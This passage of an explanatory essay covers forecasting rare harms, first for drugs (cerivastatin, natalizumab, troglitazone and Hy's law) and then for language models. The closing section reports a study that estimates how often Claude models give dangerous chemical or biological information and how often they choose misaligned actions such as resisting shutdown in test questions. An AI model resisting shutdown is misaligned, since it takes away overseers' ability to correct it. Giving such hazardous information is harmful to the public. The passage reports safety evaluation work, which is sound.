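Spontaneous reports had suggested how much worse the combination was, but they could not give the absolute rate of rhabdomyolysis. David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who testified about rofecoxib, and his colleagues measured that rate using insurance claims from 252,460 patients in 11 American health plans. Their paper, *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (2004), reports 24 hospitalized cases between 1998 and mid-2001.

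The table gives the rate for each treatment and the number of patient-years that would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The confidence intervals imply how many cases each rate is based on, and these counts add up to the 24 cases in the study.

| Treatment | Implied cases | Cases per 10,000 patient-years | Patient-years needed to see one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin alone | 9 | 0.44 | 68,000 |
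| Fibrate alone | 3 | 2.82 | 10,600 |
| Cerivastatin alone | 4 | 5.34 | 5,600 |
| One of the three other statins with a fibrate | 2 | 5.98 | 5,000 |
| Cerivastatin with a fibrate | 6 | 1,035 | 29 |

About one in ten patients who took cerivastatin with a fibrate for a year would be hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis. The estimate comes from only about 58 patient-years, and its confidence interval runs from 389 to 2,117 per 10,000. Even the lower limit is more than 70 times the rate for cerivastatin alone.

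By the same calculation, the four cases on cerivastatin alone came from about 7,500 patient-years. Patients taking both drugs therefore accounted for about 0.8% of the patient-years on cerivastatin and six of the ten cases. Putting these figures into the formula gives 0.008 × 1,035 + 0.992 × 5.34, or about 13 cases per 10,000 patient-years. That average is more than twice the risk for patients on cerivastatin alone and about an eightieth of the risk for patients on both drugs.

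Cerivastatin alone was still about 12 times as dangerous as the other statins, so the contraindication could not have made it safe even if every doctor had followed it. The danger of the drug alone had been visible in a trial. *Efficacy and safety of cerivastatin 0.8 mg in patients with hypercholesterolaemia* (2000) reports that about 1% of patients on cerivastatin had muscle symptoms together with creatine kinase more than ten times the normal limit, compared with none on placebo. Psaty and colleagues note that this meets one common definition of rhabdomyolysis. The trial paper nevertheless described the 0.8 mg dose as effective and safe, and the FDA approved it in July 2000.

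Gemfibrozil's prominence in the early reports may have made the danger of cerivastatin alone easier to overlook. In March 2000, Bayer scientists reported that cerivastatin without gemfibrozil substantially raised the risk of rhabdomyolysis compared with other statins, but Psaty and colleagues found no sign that Bayer published the analysis.

### Natalizumab and a virus most adults carry

Natalizumab (Tysabri) treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres. The drug is an antibody that stops immune cells from moving from the blood into the brain. Patients usually receive it as a monthly infusion. The FDA approved it in November 2004.

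The harm involved the JC virus, which most people never notice. Between 50% and 90% of adults have been infected with it, according to *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025). In people with weakened immunity, the virus can invade the brain and destroy the cells that make the nerves' insulation. The resulting disease, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), is often fatal and leaves many survivors disabled.

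Within months of approval, doctors recognised three cases of PML, all in people who had taken part in clinical trials. Two had multiple sclerosis and one had Crohn's disease, a bowel disease. PML is so rare outside a few groups, such as people with HIV or blood cancers, that three cases were enough to cause alarm. The makers suspended sales and trials in February 2005, according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*.

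Specialists then examined 3,116 people who had received an average of 17.9 monthly doses of natalizumab in trials, and found no further cases. The rate was therefore 1.0 per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8. Natalizumab returned to the American market in mid-2006, but patients could get it only through a restricted programme, at accredited infusion centres that reported on them every month. *Multiple sclerosis, natalizumab, and PML* describes the resulting count of PML cases as relatively complete. Epidemiologists therefore had good counts of both cases and patients, which they lacked for RotaShield.

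The overall rate then rose year after year, from 1.2 per 1,000 patients in April 2011 to 2.1 in early 2012, based on MDedge's case counts. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis* gives about 3.0 for May 2013, and by June 2015 the rate had reached 3.96. That is well above 2.8, the upper limit of the confidence interval from the trial patients. The interval accounted for chance among 3,116 people who had taken the drug for about a year and a half, but 26,600 people had taken it for at least four years by March 2013.

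### Why a larger trial does not reveal a late harm

The risk of PML depends heavily on how long a patient has been on natalizumab. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* gives a rate for each year of treatment. It omits the unit, but the rates match the overall figures only if they are cases per 1,000 patients. The last column applies the rule of three to each year.

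| Year of treatment | PML cases per 1,000 patients | Patients needed in that year to see one case |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | 50,000 |
| Second | 0.67 | 4,500 |
| Third | 1.84 | 1,600 |
| Fourth | 2.36 | 1,300 |
| Fifth | 2.33 | 1,300 |

A one-year trial would need 50,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case. A trial that kept patients on the drug for four years would need only about 600, because the rates for the first four years add up to 4.9 per 1,000. That is about 2,400 patient-years of treatment, a twentieth of the 50,000 in the one-year trial. Patient-years are interchangeable only when the risk stays constant. If it rises, treating 1,000 people for one year provides much less information than treating 250 people for four.

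Let F(t) be the share of eventual cases that have appeared by time t, and let p be the fraction of patients who eventually suffer the harm. The chance that a trial of n patients lasting until t includes a case is

1 − (1 − p·F(t))^n

When F(t) is very small, n has to be very large. When F(t) is zero, the expression is zero for any n, as it is when a trial excludes the only patients at risk. With natalizumab, less than 1% of the PML cases that occur over five years occur in the first year. The skin gel Picato, used for at most three days, was an extreme case of the same problem.

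With natalizumab, the 100 patients that guideline E1 recommends following for one year would have had a 0.6% chance of including a case of PML. Requiring four-year trials for every long-term medicine would solve this problem, but people with a disabling disease would wait years longer for an effective drug. Regulators can get some of the same information by closely following the earliest users, who reach the years of higher risk before everyone else.

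### Sorting patients by risk

Two other conditions affected the risk: having antibodies to the JC virus, a sign of past infection, and having earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system. *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues, 2012) estimated the rate for different combinations. It was about 11 per 1,000 among patients with antibodies, earlier immunosuppressant use and 25 to 48 months of treatment, and 0.09 per 1,000 or less among patients without antibodies. The average at the time, 2.1 per 1,000, was about a fifth of the first group's rate and more than 20 times the second's.

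Blood samples made the link to the virus convincing. Of the patients who developed PML, 54 had given blood before their diagnosis, and all 54 had antibodies to the virus. In a study that Glenn and colleagues cite, about 56% of patients with multiple sclerosis had them. If the antibodies were unrelated to PML, the chance that all 54 patients would have them would be far below one in a trillion. Using the same 56% in the formula for the average rate gives about 3.7 PML cases per 1,000 patients with antibodies, whatever their length of treatment.

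Robert Fox, a neurologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told Practical Neurology (2012) that "natalizumab is a different drug for different patients". Glenn and colleagues put the risk of PML at 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative for antibodies, 1 in 855 for those with a high antibody level, and 1 in 113 for those with a high level after two to four years of treatment. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* estimates that over six years, 2.7% of antibody-positive patients who had earlier taken immunosuppressants would develop PML, compared with 1.7% of those who had not.

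A patient's group can also change. In the study that Glenn and colleagues cite, 10.9% of patients who first tested negative became positive during treatment, so doctors should repeat the test about every six months. The test also misses about 2.5% of people who have the virus.

Knowing the risk factors reduced the harm less than one might expect. *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* reports that the incidence of PML had fallen only modestly by late 2015, after nearly four years of antibody testing. The rate counts every case since the drug went on sale, so a fall among current patients shows up slowly, which may be part of the explanation. More patients were also reaching the higher-risk years of treatment, and some stayed on natalizumab despite a positive test because it controlled their disease. The rate levelled off at a little over 4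 per 1,000 between 2016 and 2019 and had fallen to 3.43 per 1,000 by February 2024.

Averaged over all users, natalizumab caused PML about as often per year of treatment as cerivastatin caused rhabdomyolysis. There had been 359 cases of PML by May 2013, after roughly 279,000 patient-years of natalizumab use. That is about 13 per 10,000 patient-years, the same as the average for cerivastatin in the claims data. PML also tends to do more lasting damage than rhabdomyolysis.

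Regulators and companies treated the two drugs differently largely because of what patients would lose without them. Five other statins were on sale when cerivastatin was withdrawn, and no trial had shown that it prevented heart disease. Natalizumab controlled multiple sclerosis better than many alternatives. In figures that Glenn and colleagues quote, 39% of patients on natalizumab had no sign of disease activity after two years, compared with 22% on another drug, fingolimod. Doctors could also test a patient's blood before starting natalizumab, whereas avoiding the combination of cerivastatin and gemfibrozil depended on every prescriber knowing what else the patient was taking.

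## Troglitazone and the mild injuries that foretold severe ones

Some harms that are too rare to appear in a trial have milder forms that are common enough to show up in one. Drugs that cause liver failure in a few patients usually injure the liver slightly in many more, and an ordinary blood test can detect this. The diabetes drug troglitazone, which Warner-Lambert sold as Rezulin, had no cases of liver failure in its trials but caused dozens in ordinary use. The trials did include enough milder injuries to give a rough estimate of the danger.

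Liver damage was the most common single reason for withdrawing a drug for safety over the preceding fifty years, according to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), the agency's guidance for companies running trials. The guidance defines an injury as severe if the liver fails irreversibly and the patient dies or needs a transplant. Most of the drugs withdrawn for liver damage caused severe injury in 1 in 10,000 patients or fewer. An application to the FDA typically covers 1,000 to 3,000 patients, so it usually contains no severe cases.

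### Injuries of increasing severity

Liver cells contain an enzyme called alanine aminotransferase (ALT), which leaks into the blood when the cells are damaged. Laboratories report the blood level as a multiple of the upper limit of normal. Small rises are common in people who take no drug, so investigators usually count only levels of at least three times the limit.

In the North American trials, 48 of 2,510 patients on troglitazone (1.9%) exceeded that level, compared with 3 of 475 on placebo (0.6%), according to the later label text in *Warnings from new Rezulin package liner*. If the drug had no effect, the placebo group would have had three or fewer of the 51 cases only about 3% of the time. The table shows how many troglitazone patients reached each level of injury. Each row includes the patients in the rows below it.

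| Injury among 2,510 patients on troglitazone | Patients | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ALT above 3 times the limit | 48 | 1 in 52 |
| ALT above 8 times the limit | 19 | 1 in 132 |
| ALT above 10 times the limit | 10 | 1 in 251 |
| ALT above 30 times the limit | 5 | 1 in 502 |
| ALT above 30 times the limit, with jaundice | 2 | 1 in 1,255 |
| Liver failure | 0 | below 1 in 837 (rule of three) |

Twenty of these patients stopped taking the drug because of their liver tests, and the jaundice in the two worst cases cleared up.

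The FDA's advisers heard little of this when they met in December 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), officials did not tell them that the agency's own medical officer opposed approval, or that 11 trial patients had come off the drug with potentially life-threatening liver toxicity. *Testimony Advising the FDA to Withdraw Troglitazone (Rezulin)*, by Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen, quotes the company's claim in its briefing papers that clinically important rises in liver tests were about as common on placebo as on troglitazone. The advisers voted unanimously for approval, and the FDA approved the drug in January 1997. The first label did not require liver tests.

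Reports of liver failure began within months of the launch in March 1997. Glaxo Wellcome, which sold troglitazone in Britain, withdrew it there in December 1997. In the United States it stayed on sale until March 2000. By then the FDA had received reports of 94 cases of liver failure (Graham, Green and colleagues, 2003, *Troglitazone-induced liver failure*). Only 11 of the 89 patients with acute liver failure recovered without a transplant. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported 63 confirmed deaths from liver failure.

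### Why jaundice is the warning sign

A raised ALT shows that a drug has damaged liver cells, but not whether the liver still works. Tacrine raises liver enzymes in up to half of patients without causing severe injury. Statins, aspirin and heparin also raise enzymes in some patients but rarely if ever cause liver failure. LiverTox, a reference work on drug injuries from the US National Institutes of Health, notes that the rises on troglitazone often went away even when patients kept taking the drug. The liver can adapt to many foreign chemicals, so most mild injuries lead to nothing worse.

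Bilirubin is a better guide to whether the liver is working. The body makes this yellow pigment as it breaks down old red blood cells, and the liver removes it from the blood. The liver has far more capacity for this than it needs, so bilirubin stays normal after a modest loss of cells. If bilirubin builds up because of damage to liver cells, the patient has already lost most of that spare capacity and may not recover. The buildup causes jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes.

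The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that between 10% and 50% of patients with this combination of cell damage and jaundice died, in the years before liver transplants. Staff at the FDA began using his observation to judge new drugs and called it Hy's law. A drug meets it under three conditions:

1. More patients on the drug than in the comparison group have ALT, or the similar enzyme AST, at three or more times the upper limit of normal.
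2. At least one of those patients also has total bilirubin above twice the upper limit, without an early rise in alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that points to a blocked bile duct.
3. Nothing else explains the combination, such as viral hepatitis, existing liver disease or another drug.

*Scientific opinion on the safety of green tea catechins*, a European food-safety review that uses the rule, adds that bilirubin must not rise before ALT and, by convention, may peak up to two weeks later.

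The third condition matters a great deal because, without a check for other causes, an ordinary group of sick patients could make a harmless drug look as dangerous as troglitazone. In the early 2000s, companies tested the blood thinner ximelagatran against older drugs. In the comparison groups, 5 of 6,230 patients, or 1 in 1,246, had both raised ALT and raised bilirubin, which is almost exactly how often jaundice occurred on troglitazone.

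### From two cases to a rate of liver failure

Patients who meet Hy's law are an intermediate group between those with mild injuries and those whose livers fail, so the rate of severe injury is the product of two quantities:

rate of severe injury = rate of Hy's law cases × share of those cases that become severe

Large studies in Spain and Sweden found that about 10% of patients with jaundice and liver injury from a drug died or needed a transplant. This is the bottom of Zimmerman's range, and the FDA therefore estimates that severe injury occurs at least a tenth as often as Hy's law cases.

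For troglitazone, two cases among 2,510 patients is a rate of 1 in 1,255, which gives a forecast of 1 liver failure in 12,550 patients, or about 80 among a million users. The rule of three gives only an upper limit of 1 in 837, so the number of liver failures among a million users could have been anywhere from zero to about 1,200.

Looking for the milder form of injury reduces the number of patients a trial needs by a factor of ten. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 patients, a trial of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including a case. Hy's law cases would occur in about 1 in 1,000 patients, so the same trial has a 95% chance of including at least one.

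The troglitazone forecast is imprecise because it is based on two patients. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.24 to 7.2, so the forecast could range from 1 in 104,000 to 1 in 3,500, even if the one-tenth ratio is exactly right. The ratio is also uncertain. If half the patients with jaundice went on to liver failure, the top of Zimmerman's range, the central forecast would be 1 in 2,510.

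The rate of liver failure can also be estimated from other levels of injury. Wolfe began with the five patients with the highest ALT, 1 in 500, and guessed that a fifth of such patients would suffer liver failure if nobody monitored them, which gave a rate of 1 in 2,500. He presented this estimate in March 1999, when people had already died, but it used only data from before approval. A later trial gives his guess some support. In a National Institutes of Health diabetes prevention study, 2 of 585 people on troglitazone had ALT above 30 times the upper limit of normal, and one of them died of liver failure despite a transplant. Across both sets of trials, one of the seven patients with ALT that high had liver failure.

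The lowest threshold in that study, ALT at three times the limit, would have been a poor starting point for extrapolation. ALT reached that level in 4.3% of people on troglitazone and 3.6% on placebo, a small difference that was little indication of the two extreme cases. Researchers who forecast rare outputs of language models from graded measurements also have to extrapolate from more common events to rarer ones.

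The estimates of how often troglitazone actually caused liver failure differ widely.

| Estimate | Liver failure, one case in |
|---|---|
| Forecast from two jaundice cases, one-tenth rule | 12,550 patients |
| Wolfe, from the five highest ALT results | 2,500 patients |
| Warner-Lambert, March 1999 | 57,000 patients |
| Graham, March 1999 | 1,800 patients |
| Graham and colleagues, after 26 months of use | 600 to 1,500 patients |
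| FDA, 2009, from the trials | 3,000 to 10,000 patients |

David Graham of the FDA gave his figure to the agency's advisers in March 1999, and a company official gave the much lower one at the same meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Advised to Restrict Rezulin Use for Diabetes* reports that much of the disagreement was about under-reporting. Graham believed that doctors reported only 10% of deaths and transplants, and the company thought the share was far higher. Unlike with RotaShield, nobody had measured the actual share.

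If Graham and colleagues are right, the forecast from the two jaundice cases was about ten times too low, partly because the trials were short. Trial patients took the drug for 24 to 48 weeks, but Graham and colleagues found a raised risk from the first month of use through at least month 26, so more patients were harmed as use continued.

However, *A cohort study of the incidence of serious acute liver injury*, which used medical records, found a lower rate of unexplained acute liver failure or injury among troglitazone users (0.10 cases per 1,000 person-years) than among people taking insulin (0.15) or metformin (0.12). Graham and colleagues' estimate is equivalent to 0.3 to 0.8 liver failures per 1,000 person-years, three to eight times as many, even though the cohort study also counted lesser injuries. But the cohort study had only 35 cases across all its groups, so its rate for any one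 drug is imprecise. The FDA's later range of 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10,000 is the most defensible estimate. The one-tenth forecast came close to that range, which is still a much higher risk than most patients would accept from a diabetes pill when alternatives exist.

Investigators could have made a rough version of this forecast in 1996, since Zimmerman had published his observation in 1978. The one-tenth ratio came later. The FDA's guidance traces it to a 2001 talk and cites the 2005 Spanish and Swedish studies as confirmation.

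### How well the rule predicts

The guidance describes several other drugs whose trials included Hy's law cases. The table applies the one-tenth rule to the counts.

| Drug | Unexplained Hy's law cases | Forecast of severe injury | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilevalol (blood pressure) | 2 in about 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Never approved in the US; a study in Portugal found fatal liver injury |
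| Bromfenac (pain) | 2 in 1,195 | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 10,000 after approval |
| Ximelagatran (blood clots) | 13 in 6,948 | 1 in 5,300 | At least one death from liver injury in the trials |

In ximelagatran's longer trials, 37 patients had raised ALT and bilirubin together, and at least 13 of those cases had no other explanation. The forecast implies about 1.3 severe cases among the 6,948 patients, which is consistent with the one death that investigators tied most clearly to the liver. The drug's makers withdrew it from 22 countries in February 2006.

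Bromfenac's real rate is harder to compare with its forecast. Because of the liver results, the FDA approved it for no more than ten days' use, but doctors prescribed it for longer to people with arthritis. All the severe cases were in patients who took it for more than ten days. The rate of 1 in 10,000 also counts short-term users, so it is probably too low for patients who took the drug for longer.

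The FDA's guidance reports no drug that produced Hy's law cases and then proved safe in wide use. This is weaker evidence for Hy's law than it seems, because companies often abandon a drug after such a case. After a single case in trials of tasosartan, a blood pressure drug, the FDA asked for data from many more patients. The company abandoned the drug, so nobody learned whether it would have caused liver failure. Hy's law may have stopped some safe drugs this way without anyone finding out.

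A single case can mislead. In a malaria trial, a three-year-old girl met the criteria after taking pyronaridine-artesunate, but her blood tests returned to normal within 21 days. When staff mistakenly treated her again four months later, she had no further significant liver problem, according to *Hepatic safety of repeated treatment with pyronaridine‐artesunate versus artemether–lumefantrine*. Malaria itself can raise bilirubin by destroying red blood cells, so the drug may not have been the cause. The FDA treats one case as worrying and two as highly predictive.

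A rule based only on raised enzymes would have produced many more errors. It would have counted against aspirin, heparin and the statins, which many millions of people take to prevent heart attacks.

*Biomarkers in DILI*, a review of tests for drug-induced liver injury, notes that most patients who meet Hy's law recover fully. This fits the one-tenth ratio, and it means the rule is much more informative about a drug than about an individual patient. The review also questions the second condition, because studies have found that high alkaline phosphatase does not protect patients from liver failure. The condition could therefore exclude some patients who are in danger.

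### Harms without a mild form to count

The method depends on the severe harm passing through a milder stage that investigators know how to measure. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can cause brain damage from a build-up of ammonia without a notable rise in liver enzymes. Fialuridine, an experimental antiviral, caused only modest acute liver injury while it disabled the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and patients' organs failed over months. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, blocked the flow of bile, sometimes fatally in elderly patients. The second condition of Hy's law is designed to exclude injuries of that kind.

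Trials that end too early can also miss the mild injuries. Ximelagatran showed no excess of raised liver enzymes in short trials after joint surgery. In trials longer than 35 days, 7.6% of patients on ximelagatran had ALT above three times the upper limit of normal, compared with 1.1% on warfarin. Bromfenac looked nearly harmless in short trials for pain. Among troglitazone patients with raised ALT, levels peaked after a median of 121 days, so a three-month trial would have missed most of the peaks. When a harm appears late, as PML did with natalizumab, its warning signs may also appear late.

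Trial safety rules also keep some mild injuries from becoming severe. When investigators stop a drug because a patient's ALT has risen, they protect the patient but lose evidence that would identify a dangerous drug. Patients outside the trial, whose doctors test them less often, will have severe injuries at a higher rate than the trial suggests.

### How the FDA uses the rule

The FDA still lists the 2009 guidance as final. It is not legally binding, but it tells companies what the agency expects to see. Early trials should test liver enzymes and bilirubin every two to four weeks for at least the first few months. If a patient's ALT or AST exceeds three times the limit, investigators should repeat the tests within 48 to 72 hours and look for other causes. They should consider stopping the drug under any of these conditions:

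- ALT or AST exceeds eight times the limit, or stays above five times the limit for more than two weeks.
- ALT or AST exceeds three times the limit and bilirubin exceeds twice the limit, or the blood is slow to clot.
- ALT or AST exceeds three times the limit and the patient has symptoms such as nausea, fever or pain over the liver.

The threshold for stopping a drug is higher than three times the upper limit of normal because investigators need to learn whether patients adapt to the drug, as they do with tacrine.

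Companies should report a possible Hy's law case to the FDA immediately, before ruling out other causes, and describe each case in detail in the application for approval. In slides for an FDA training course, Avigan (2018) still used dilevalol and troglitazone as the examples for trial investigators.

The FDA also combines Hy's law with the rule of three when a trial has no cases at all. If none of 3,000 well-observed patients meets the criteria, the rate of such cases is probably no higher than 1 in 1,000, and the rate of severe injury no higher than about 1 in 10,000. Most programmes are smaller. For the median ordinary medicine in the EU, studied in 1,787 people, the upper limit for severe injury is about 1 in 6,000, which would still allow some 170 liver failures among a million users. The calculation also assumes that patients took the drug for long enough, and the limit is too low if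 more than 10% of cases become severe.

### Why monthly blood tests did not prevent liver failure

Once liver failures began, the FDA and Warner-Lambert tried to make troglitazone safe by asking doctors to test patients' blood and stop the drug if the liver enzyme ALT rose. The October 1997 label recommended three tests in the first six months of treatment, and the December 1997 label recommended seven. Four letters to doctors between 1997 and 1999 urged careful use and regular testing.

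Most doctors did not follow the advice. *Impact of regulatory labeling for troglitazone and rosiglitazone on hepatic enzyme monitoring* (Cluxton, Li and colleagues, 2005) examined insurance claims for 7,226 troglitazone patients in Ohio's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. Before the warnings, fewer than 9% had a liver test before starting the drug. The share rose to 14% after the first two letters, peaked at about 26%, and fell to 18% after the fourth letter, by which time a rival drug, rosiglitazone, was also on sale.

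Wolfe obtained records from a teaching hospital, where one might expect better practice. Of 91 patients who started troglitazone after the first warning, 36 had a baseline test. None of the 21 patients who had started since December 1997 and stayed on the drug for at least six months had all seven recommended tests. They averaged two, and six had none. Graham told the FDA's advisers that fewer than 1% of patients were having the recommended tests after six months of use.

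Doctors probably found the tests easier to neglect because the harm was rare. At the forecast rate of 1 in 12,550, they would have to do about 88,000 tests in the first six months for every patient who would eventually suffer liver failure, and even at Graham's rate of 1 in 1,800, about 12,600. A doctor with a few dozen patients on the drug could skip every test and most likely never see a bad result.

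Perfect compliance would not have solved the problem, because the injury progressed too quickly. Graham and colleagues found 19 patients who went from normal liver function to irreversible injury within a month. They did not know the time course in the other 70 acute cases, but concluded that most had probably deteriorated just as fast, because these patients were clinically almost indistinguishable from the 19. Patients with jaundice developed brain damage from liver failure, received a transplant or died after an average of 24 days.

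Suppose the injury is detectable but still reversible for w days, and doctors test every T days, with T longer than w. The chance that a test falls within those w days is w/T. If w were ten, a number chosen for illustration, monthly tests would catch a third of cases, and two tests in six months about a ninth. The laboratory would also have to return the result, and the patient stop the drug, before the ten days were over.

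Two deaths in clinical trials showed that this was a practical problem. One was the participant in the diabetes prevention study and the other was a patient in a Warner-Lambert trial, and both had been tested as the FDA recommended. Graham said that jaundice was the first sign of trouble in most cases, and "by then--the horse is out of the barn". Two cases of jaundice in a trial could warn about the drug's effect on a million people, but jaundice came too late to be much use to the patient who had it.

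Monitoring does work for some drugs. Patients who take isoniazid to prevent tuberculosis learn to watch for early symptoms such as nausea and fatigue, and stopping the drug promptly seems to prevent severe injury. With troglitazone, doctors had no way to identify at-risk patients beforehand and little time to act once the injury began. Saul Genuth, a consultant to the FDA, told the March 1999 meeting that nobody could completely prevent the liver damage because it was so unpredictable, and that doctors would never carry out a monitoring scheme perfectly (Pink Sheet).

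The advisers nevertheless voted to keep troglitazone on sale in combination with other diabetes drugs, though they voted 8 to 4 against its use on its own. That same week, British regulators refused to let Glaxo Wellcome bring it back. In June 1999 the FDA restricted it to patients who had already tried other treatments, saying it still benefited some of them (Los Angeles Times). Warner-Lambert withdrew troglitazone the following March. By then doctors could prescribe rosiglitazone or pioglitazone, which lowered blood sugar in the same way with little or no sign of liver damage.

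## Experiments that forecast rare language model outputs

Drug reviewers used Hy's law to forecast liver failures from milder injuries, and AI researchers have looked for a similar early sign of rare failures in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of inputs, but it may process billions a day after release. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test inputs, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 3,000 failures per million answers.

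Researchers can give a language model the same input, or query, many times from the same starting point. Doctors cannot repeat a patient's exposure to a drug in this way. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore produce a refusal on most tries and a harmful answer on a rare one.

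A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a particular unwanted output. For a query that produced a harmless answer in testing, this probability might be 1 in 50 or 1 in a trillion. Like a blood test for liver enzymes, it can show how close a model came to failing.

### Extending a line from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures among many more queries than they had tested. If a model answers n queries once each, and their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is

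1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for a drug trial with a separate risk for each patient. The total risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%.

Often, though, a few queries carry most of the risk, so the researchers concentrated on the top of the range. They defined a threshold, Q(n), that one query in n exceeds. A model that answers 10,000 queries should meet about one with an elicitation probability above Q(10,000). With only 1,000 test queries, nobody can observe that threshold directly, so they estimated it in five steps:

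1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least as high. Among 1,000 queries, the share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten points: log(share) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
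5. Set the share to 1/n for the larger number of queries, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back to a probability.

The score is needed because a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose the top 1 in 100 test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have probabilities of at least 1 in 100,000. If this threshold kept rising tenfold for every tenfold increase in queries, it would reach 1 at 100 million queries and then exceed it. The score can take any value, positive or negative, so every point on a line drawn through the scores converts back to a valid probability.

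If the line is straight on the score's scale, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same fraction. In this invented example, log₁₀ p goes from −6 to −5, so the fraction is 5/6. The table applies that fraction to each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | log₁₀ p | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −5 | 1 in 100,000 |
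| 10,000 (forecast) | −4.17 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −3.47 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −2.89 | 1 in 780 |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of curves. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given level falls in a straight line as the level rises. The theory does not guarantee that elicitation scores belong to this family. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with the way language models' errors fall as training increases. That argument is loose, so the case for the method depends on how well its forecasts matched the data.

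### How close the forecasts came

In the main experiment, a version of Claude that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then measured elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions, which had not had safety training. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

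The researchers divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that represented use after release. They used each test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the larger set, then compared the forecast with the measured value. Their baseline was a simpler method that fits a normal curve to the scores of all the test queries and extrapolates from the curve.

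Errors are on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The mean error was 1.7 (a factor of about 50) for the straight-line method and 2.4 (about 250) for the baseline. The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000.

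These misses matter less than their size suggests, because most of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasting 1 in a trillion when the truth is 1 in a billion is an error of 3 orders of magnitude, but either probability is negligible over a few thousand queries. A probability of 1 in a billion would matter for a model that answers billions of queries. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the mean error by about 0.7.

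The direction of the errors was more reassuring, since the straight-line method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Jones and colleagues also forecast other quantities, including how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. For these they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model. The table gives the mean errors on the same logarithmic scale.

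| Forecast quantity | Straight-line method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to draw a key word of that sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one such sentence in up to 500,000 answers | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned choice likely | 1.05 | 4.1 |

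The baseline did worst at forecasting how many queries or system prompts would exceed a high threshold. It relies on the spread of ordinary queries, and a modest error in estimating the highest scores becomes a very large error in the forecast frequency. In the second row, its error rose from 3.3 with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000.

The small forecasting errors for misaligned choices are weak evidence about how models behave in real use. The questions were artificial, each offered only two options, and a model may act differently when carrying out a task than when choosing an answer.

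Using a fixed harmful sentence also simplified the problem. A model's own token probabilities give the chance of one exact sentence in a single calculation, but a model can convey the same information in many other ways. For a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had a mean error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 from using the highest probability in the test set. The results suggest that the method also works on free-form answers, though an answer containing a key word may not be useful to someone planning harm.

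These forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and a straight line fitted to ten points cannot show whether the true curve bends further out. The ten highest scores also vary between test sets. Averaging forecasts from many test sets cut the error for the share of queries above a threshold by about half.

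### Asking the same question 10,000 times

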